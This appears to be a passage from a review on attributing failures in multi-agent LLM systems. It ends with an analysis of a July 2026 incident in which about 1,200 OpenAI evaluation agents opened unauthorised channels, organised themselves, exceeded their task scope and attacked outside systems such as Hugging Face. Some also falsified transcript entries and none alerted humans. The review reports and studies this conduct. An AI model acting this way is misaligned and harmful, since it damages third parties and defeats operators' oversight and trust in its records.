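| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess, as reported | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No method was best at identifying both the agent responsible for a failure and the step where the error occurred. Reading the whole log at once helped the model compare the agents, but it found the exact step more often when it read the log gradually. Step-level accuracy fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

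The comparison with random guessing may be too harsh. The reported chance of guessing the right step in a CaptainAgent log is 19%, but *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of these logs as 8.7 steps. With that average and lengths between 5 and 10 steps, a uniformly random guess would be right at most about 13% of the time.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A designer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, even if many of the individual attributions were wrong. However, this result covers only one system, and a method that always selected the web-browsing agent would also have been right.

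### Following errors through a log

Newer methods identify which earlier steps each step took information from. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which uses a language model to divide a log into subtasks and graph the dependencies between subtasks, agents and steps. The model also writes down what each subtask needed to succeed. CHIEF then works backwards from the subtasks that fell short to the agents involved and their individual steps. Finally, it sets aside errors inherited from earlier steps and errors that the team later corrected.

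CHIEF has a rule for loops in which an orchestrator and a worker keep repeating a failed exchange. It attributes the failure to the orchestrator if the orchestrator keeps giving essentially the same order, and to the worker if the orchestrator changes its plan sensibly and the worker still fails. An analyst applying this rule to the market-report team would first need to know that the writer usually directs the work, since the analyst could learn little from the manager's few messages about why a loop continued.

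*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces the information used there back to its sources. It then works forward, labelling where an error began and where agents passed it on, changed it or corrected it. In the example above, the researcher would be the source of the false figure and the writer a carrier. EMFA searches separately for loops, and a model judges which of up to four possible corrections would have prevented the failure.

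DCFA also uses a dependency graph and estimates how much the outcome would improve if particular steps were correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues compare CHIEF with an older method, FAMAS, which replays the failed task repeatedly and statistically analyses the differences between runs.

The next table gives agent-level accuracy, then step-level accuracy, as percentages on Who&When only. "Answer known" means the method received the correct answer to the original task.

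| Method | Answer known | Magentic-One logs | CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once, GPT-4o | no | 53.4; 3.5 | 51.1; 13.5 |
| CHIEF | no | 72.4; 29.3 | 68.8; 45.6 |
| EMFA | no | 74.1; 32.8 | 66.7; 50.0 |
| CHIEF | yes | 77.6; 29.3 | 76.8; 52.0 |
| FAMAS | yes | 62.1; 41.4 | 55.6; 23.8 |
| DCFA, best of six models | yes | –; 24.1 | –; 53.2 |

Without being given the correct answer, EMFA found the labelled step in half of the short logs and about a third of the long ones. This is a large improvement on the original methods, but EMFA found the step in only two more of the 58 Magentic-One logs than CHIEF did. FAMAS found the right step most often in those logs, though it used nearly eight times as many tokens per log as CHIEF.

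CHIEF used DeepSeek-V3.2 and EMFA used GPT-4o, so the comparison reflects differences between the models as well as the methods. EMFA did worse with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests that its prompts may suit GPT-4o particularly well. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, so better results may already be possible. CHIEF retrieves worked solutions to other tasks from the two collections that supplied the Who&When tasks, so it may do less well on tasks without such examples.

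### What fuller records add

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using modules count as separate components. For every step, it records the instructions and context the agent received as well as its output. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. For example, if the manager had told the researcher to enter 12% as a placeholder, the researcher's output would make the figure look invented, but its input would show the manager's instruction.

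Chen and colleagues had a language-model agent inspect the records and gave it the correct answers to the tasks. The table gives the agent's accuracy with different amounts of information. The "system description" includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's architecture.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
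| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| All of these | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus replay | 67% | 33% |

The reported 76% improvement in finding the step is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. Adding the system description to the outputs and inputs raised agent-level accuracy from 57% to 66%. This is some evidence that knowing the specified organisation helps an analyst, but the description also includes the program code and the task, so knowledge of the roles may explain only part of the gain. The benchmark's labels also depend partly on duties, so a method without information about them would be at a disadvantage.

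In the replay, the software changed the input at a suspected step to steer the agent away from the error, then observed the next three steps. This did not fully test whether a correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps partly because many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step did not guarantee success. Replay raised step-level accuracy by 3 percentage points, or about seven of the 220 runs.

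Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. When Chen and colleagues divided its failures into three equal groups by when the decisive step occurred, step-level accuracy was 8% for the earliest group and 52% for the latest. They suggest that a bad plan or assignment may have no visible effect until much later. This makes it harder to evaluate a chain of command, since the agents at the top often make their main decisions early.

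### Agents that investigate their own failures

The agents in a team can also investigate its failures. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026), a separate model first lists the components in which a failure could begin. Each agent then reviews its own behaviour, notes anything suspicious about the other agents and lists suspects. In the full version, the agents next read each other's reports and ask each other questions. Finally, each agent votes in private and may name several components or none.

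POIROT gives more weight to an agent's vote against itself, on the assumption that it has the best access to its own behaviour. The weight of a vote is

0.25 + ½(1 − *d*/*N*),

where *N* is the number of components and *d* is the number of components on which the vote differs from one accusing only the voter. With four agents and no other components, a vote against only oneself has a weight of 0.75, and a vote against one colleague has a weight of 0.5.

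Suppose the manager and the writer vote against the researcher over the false sales figure, while the researcher and the checker vote against the checker. A simple count gives a two-two tie. With the weights, the researcher scores 1.0 and the checker scores 1.25, so POIROT selects the checker.

The researchers tested POIROT on 121 of the CaptainAgent logs from Who&When and on a new benchmark, BLAME, which covers a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a trading firm with twelve agents. They planted the faults in BLAME themselves, so they knew the right answers without relying on annotators. They compared POIROT with a single model that read the whole log, using three models on three sets of tests. The full version of POIROT did better in eight of the nine comparisons. A version in which agents reviewed their own work and voted without sharing reports did better in all nine, by up to 50 percentage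 points. When agents read one another's reports before voting, they tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one, and questioning one another did not restore the lost accuracy.

POIROT's last step takes the number of components at fault as an input and selects that many of the highest-scoring components. An analyst investigating a real failure would not know this number. If the single model was not given it, part of POIROT's advantage may have come from this extra information.

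POIROT looks for the component that failed rather than checking whether each agent kept to its role, but some of the planted faults are easy to recognise only if one knows the roles. In the trading firm, the Safe Analyst is supposed to argue for caution, but in one test it argues for taking the greatest possible risk. In a team without roles, this would be an ordinary opinion in a debate.

### Whether fixed roles make failures easier to trace

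None of these studies compares failure attribution in fixed-role and self-organised teams on the same tasks. The claimed advantage of roles may be plausible, but these studies do not test it.

The closest comparison comes from TraceElephant, which ran CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on tasks from the same two collections. Magentic-One has a fixed set of specialised agents, while CaptainAgent assembles a different team for each task. With full records and the correct answers, the same attribution method identified the right agent in 67.1% of CaptainAgent's failures and 67.0% of Magentic-One's, and the right step in 30.6% and 30.8% respectively.

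These results give no sign that a permanent set of roles helps, but they are weak evidence about self-organisation. CaptainAgent's controller assigns the roles in each team, so the agents do not choose them. The systems also failed in different ways, and their runs differed in length, averaging 20.5 model calls for CaptainAgent and 29.3 for Magentic-One. On Who&When, methods usually found the right step more often in CaptainAgent's logs, but those logs are much shorter, so little can be concluded about roles from the difference.

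A controlled experiment could plant the same fault in two teams that differ only in whether the designer assigns the roles. Under the TraceElephant rule, assigning a duty to the checker changes which agent counts as the culprit, so the two teams could have different culprits even if they behaved identically. Researchers could avoid this by treating the planted fault as the right answer in both teams.

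### Failures without a single culprit

Choosing the earliest decisive error is a convention for breaking ties. In the invented-figure example, correcting either the researcher or the checker would have saved the report, and a designer might reasonably want to fix both. A benchmark that accepts only one answer counts the other as wrong.

Some failures have no decisive error. For example, when two researchers independently supply the same wrong figure, correcting one leaves the other's in place. Zhang and colleagues' definition is ambiguous in this case because the actions after the corrected step are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would correct the second researcher too and make the first researcher's error decisive. Liao and colleagues instead let the rest of the run unfold from the correction, in which case neither error is decisive.

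Wang, Wang and colleagues extend the definition to such cases by selecting the correction that reduces the failure most. In one Magentic-One run, the agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA selected step 12, because correcting either earlier step would have improved the answer but not fully repaired it.

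This extension can favour later errors. DCFA simulates correcting the steps in order and credits each step with the improvement its correction adds. If two corrections are both necessary, the first brings no improvement on its own and the second receives all the credit, whereas the usual convention would favour the first. CHIEF assumes a single root cause, and Wang, Wu and colleagues have not tested it on failures that build up from many small mistakes.

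Language models' outputs also vary between reruns, but the definition assumes that a correction either makes the team succeed or doesn't. If correcting the researcher's action raises the team's success rate from 20% to 70%, an analyst has to decide whether that improvement is large enough to call the error decisive.

Human experts sometimes disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. The annotators of Who&When were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before the annotators discussed their differences, it was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Both groups settled on one answer per failure, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements. A method's answer may therefore be defensible even when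 it differs from the labelled step, and a lead of two or three points over another method may mean little. Wang, Wang and colleagues recommend using DCFA to help people debug a system, and warn against treating it as an automated mechanism for accountability.

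## An organisation observed among agents meant to work alone

In July 2026, an organisation formed among agents that OpenAI intended to work alone, unlike the deliberately assembled teams in the benchmarks for failure attribution. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task and isolated environment. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents went beyond the permitted scope of their tasks and acted against outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

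In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

It is unusually easy to judge whether the agents in this case conformed to their specification. In the terms of the MOISE+ model, the specification had no links between agents, not even acquaintance links, so every message between them was a breach, whatever it contained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accordingly describes the agents' channels as unauthorised. But the specification had no roles to compare with the agents' division of work, so the investigators had to infer that division entirely from the records.

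### The division of work

The agent that started the main exchange had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task joined, and the first agent passed on its notes because the second had a much larger budget left. The second agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those that agents gave one another while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July but had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when it was less active and other coordinators were busier.

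Agents that received assignments often delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had at some point received work that came from the main coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 570 of the 1,200 agents. It is also slightly unclear which agents the sample represents, because Wijk and colleagues call the 30 "downstream agents" in a figure title in the web version.

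About 95% of the participants were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had given them personas or roles, but they took up different positions, partly according to how much budget they had left. The main coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. Agents with identical tasks also formed teams.

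The agents developed norms for shared work. An "owner" was in charge of a file or project, and agents used "HOLD" to tell others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. These words created duties during the run, much as logged commitments do. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped answering and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to change it. The teammate looked up how long the group had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it for taking over.

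Another agent asked the group for consent before emailing a researcher outside the company. A colleague vetoed the email on ethical grounds, and the first agent seems to have complied.

The norms did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and proceeded when none arrived. Another found that somebody had changed a shared project despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. Some agents then began to verify who had sent important orders, although at least one acted on such an order without checking.

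Early on 12 July, many runs ended at the same moment, for reasons the investigators do not know. By then, all eleven agents that their analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but the loss of these leaders is not the only possible explanation, because many ordinary members had stopped too and the attack had produced little that was useful to the agents. On 13 July, another agent was coordinating part of the remaining work. A later set of agents found the old messages and adopted the practice of verifying senders, so at least one norm outlasted many of the agents that had developed it.

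### Assignments and obedience

The coordinator's share of assignments measures how much it tried to direct the other agents, whereas an instruction graph would count only the instructions they accepted. Wijk and colleagues do not report an acceptance rate, but some of their other findings are relevant.

The investigators had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 participants that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In 97 cases, the reasons included wanting information about how the tasks were scored, and in 25 they included an assignment or a division of labour. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. Still, most agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful, and only a minority because of orders.

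An assignment could influence an agent without binding it, and agents responded differently to pressure. One reasoned that it "should obey collective" and promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. When another agent pressed it to honour its commitment, it apparently gave in, though the analysis does not make clear whether it ran the experiment. An agent that had proposed a different kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too high.

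The best evidence of the main coordinator's influence is that a line of experiments resumed after it stepped in. Other agents had started the experiments on 9 July, but the work had largely stopped by the time the coordinator made it a priority, appointed a series of owners and told those owners to recruit volunteers. However, many new agents joined on 10 and 11 July, and one of them might have restarted the experiments without the coordinator.

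### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

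Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the outlook of whichever agent they were reading about, and might therefore exaggerate how well the group coordinated. This matters for claims about organisation because messages full of owners, deadlines and vetoes can suggest a well-run project even if hardly any agents kept to them. The investigators searched all the transcripts for team structures but had little time to read the results.

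The main coordinator was an agent that called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix that OpenAI redacted. Because their records were incomplete, the investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects. They learned that it was an agent only on their third visit. Until then, they had worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set contains a little over 90%. The investigators had an agent trace 100 randomly chosen messages, and for 93 of them, it found the exact action that sent the message.

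The classification of messages is much less certain. A search for typical wording sorted about 70,300 messages, excluding files, into categories. About 53% shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only 5% were coordination, such as assignments and vetoes. But the search relies on how a message opens. One of the main coordinator's assignments opens as a reply, so it would count as sharing information. The true share of coordination may well be higher.

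The estimates of the coordinator's own share are also uncertain because they compare counts from two methods of identifying assignments. If one method finds twice as many assignments as the other in the same messages, the true share could be half the estimate or double it. The decline from 20% to 5% is probably more reliable than either figure, if the methods' errors stayed about the same over time.

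In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified some entries. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed better-hidden ones. The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. In a check against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make an action appear to follow an instruction that it had actually preceded.

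### Responsibility for what the group did

OpenAI's specification required each agent to stay within its own task and gave none a duty to lead or obey the others. About 1,200 agents departed from the isolation OpenAI had intended by joining the exchange. Since the specification doesn't rank them, an analyst can't use it to identify the main coordinator and has to consider what each agent's actions caused.

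The record supports the claim that the main coordinator organised a large part of the group's early projects, but not that it was to blame for the whole attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues believe that the founder prompted the first steps towards the attack. Other agents led the attack itself, and the main coordinator sent some related assignments once it was under way. Blaming the main coordinator because it was the most prominent would repeat the mistake of blaming the manager for the market report.

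Removing the coordinator might not have stopped its own projects either, since many agents were already working on them when it began assigning tasks. Rerunning the group without the coordinator would help test this. But OpenAI told the investigators it had deactivated the research model after the incident and withdrawn it from research use, so they could not query the model.

An assignment from another agent is a weak excuse for the agent that received it. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they or others were doing was outside their tasks, and at least one declined to join the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some recipients may still have treated assignments as legitimate instructions, since the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, according to an OpenAI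 researcher. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which also makes it hard to say how much any one of them contributed (the "problem of many hands").

The most relevant evidence about the operators is the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were communicating. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline and restricted the agents' access, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at that time that the agents' communication was significant.

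This is fairly strong evidence that people at OpenAI had relevant warnings before the July runs and could have stopped them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is less clear who should have acted, because the staff who knew about the messages were not the leaders who would have had to recognise their importance. The chronology also does not establish that stopping the June evaluation would have prevented the July attack.

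The chronology also comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they state that it made no undisclosed redactions important to their conclusions. Their investigation is therefore much better evidence about the agents' conduct than about the operators'.

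### Frequency and cause

One case cannot show how often isolated agents organise themselves. This one was investigated because it led to a serious attack, and the transcripts cover only agents that joined the exchange. OpenAI redacted the exact number of agents it started, so the share that joined is uncertain: about 6% if there were 20,000, or 1.5% if there were 80,000. Agents at OpenAI had already left one another messages during training in May, and Wijk and colleagues mention similar reports about other companies' agents. These reports show that such contact has happened more than once, but estimating its frequency would require counting the agents that could have made contact and didn't.

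The cause is also uncertain, because several possible causes were present at once. The creators of the cybersecurity test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted method, which gave many agents a reason to look for help. Some had budgets large enough to run for days, and a great many ran at once. Most were also copies of a model that OpenAI had trained during a period when agents could exchange messages without permission, so they may already have been in the habit of collaborating. In that case the organisation would still be emergent, but training before July would partly explain it. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for instance by giving the same model only tasks it could solve.
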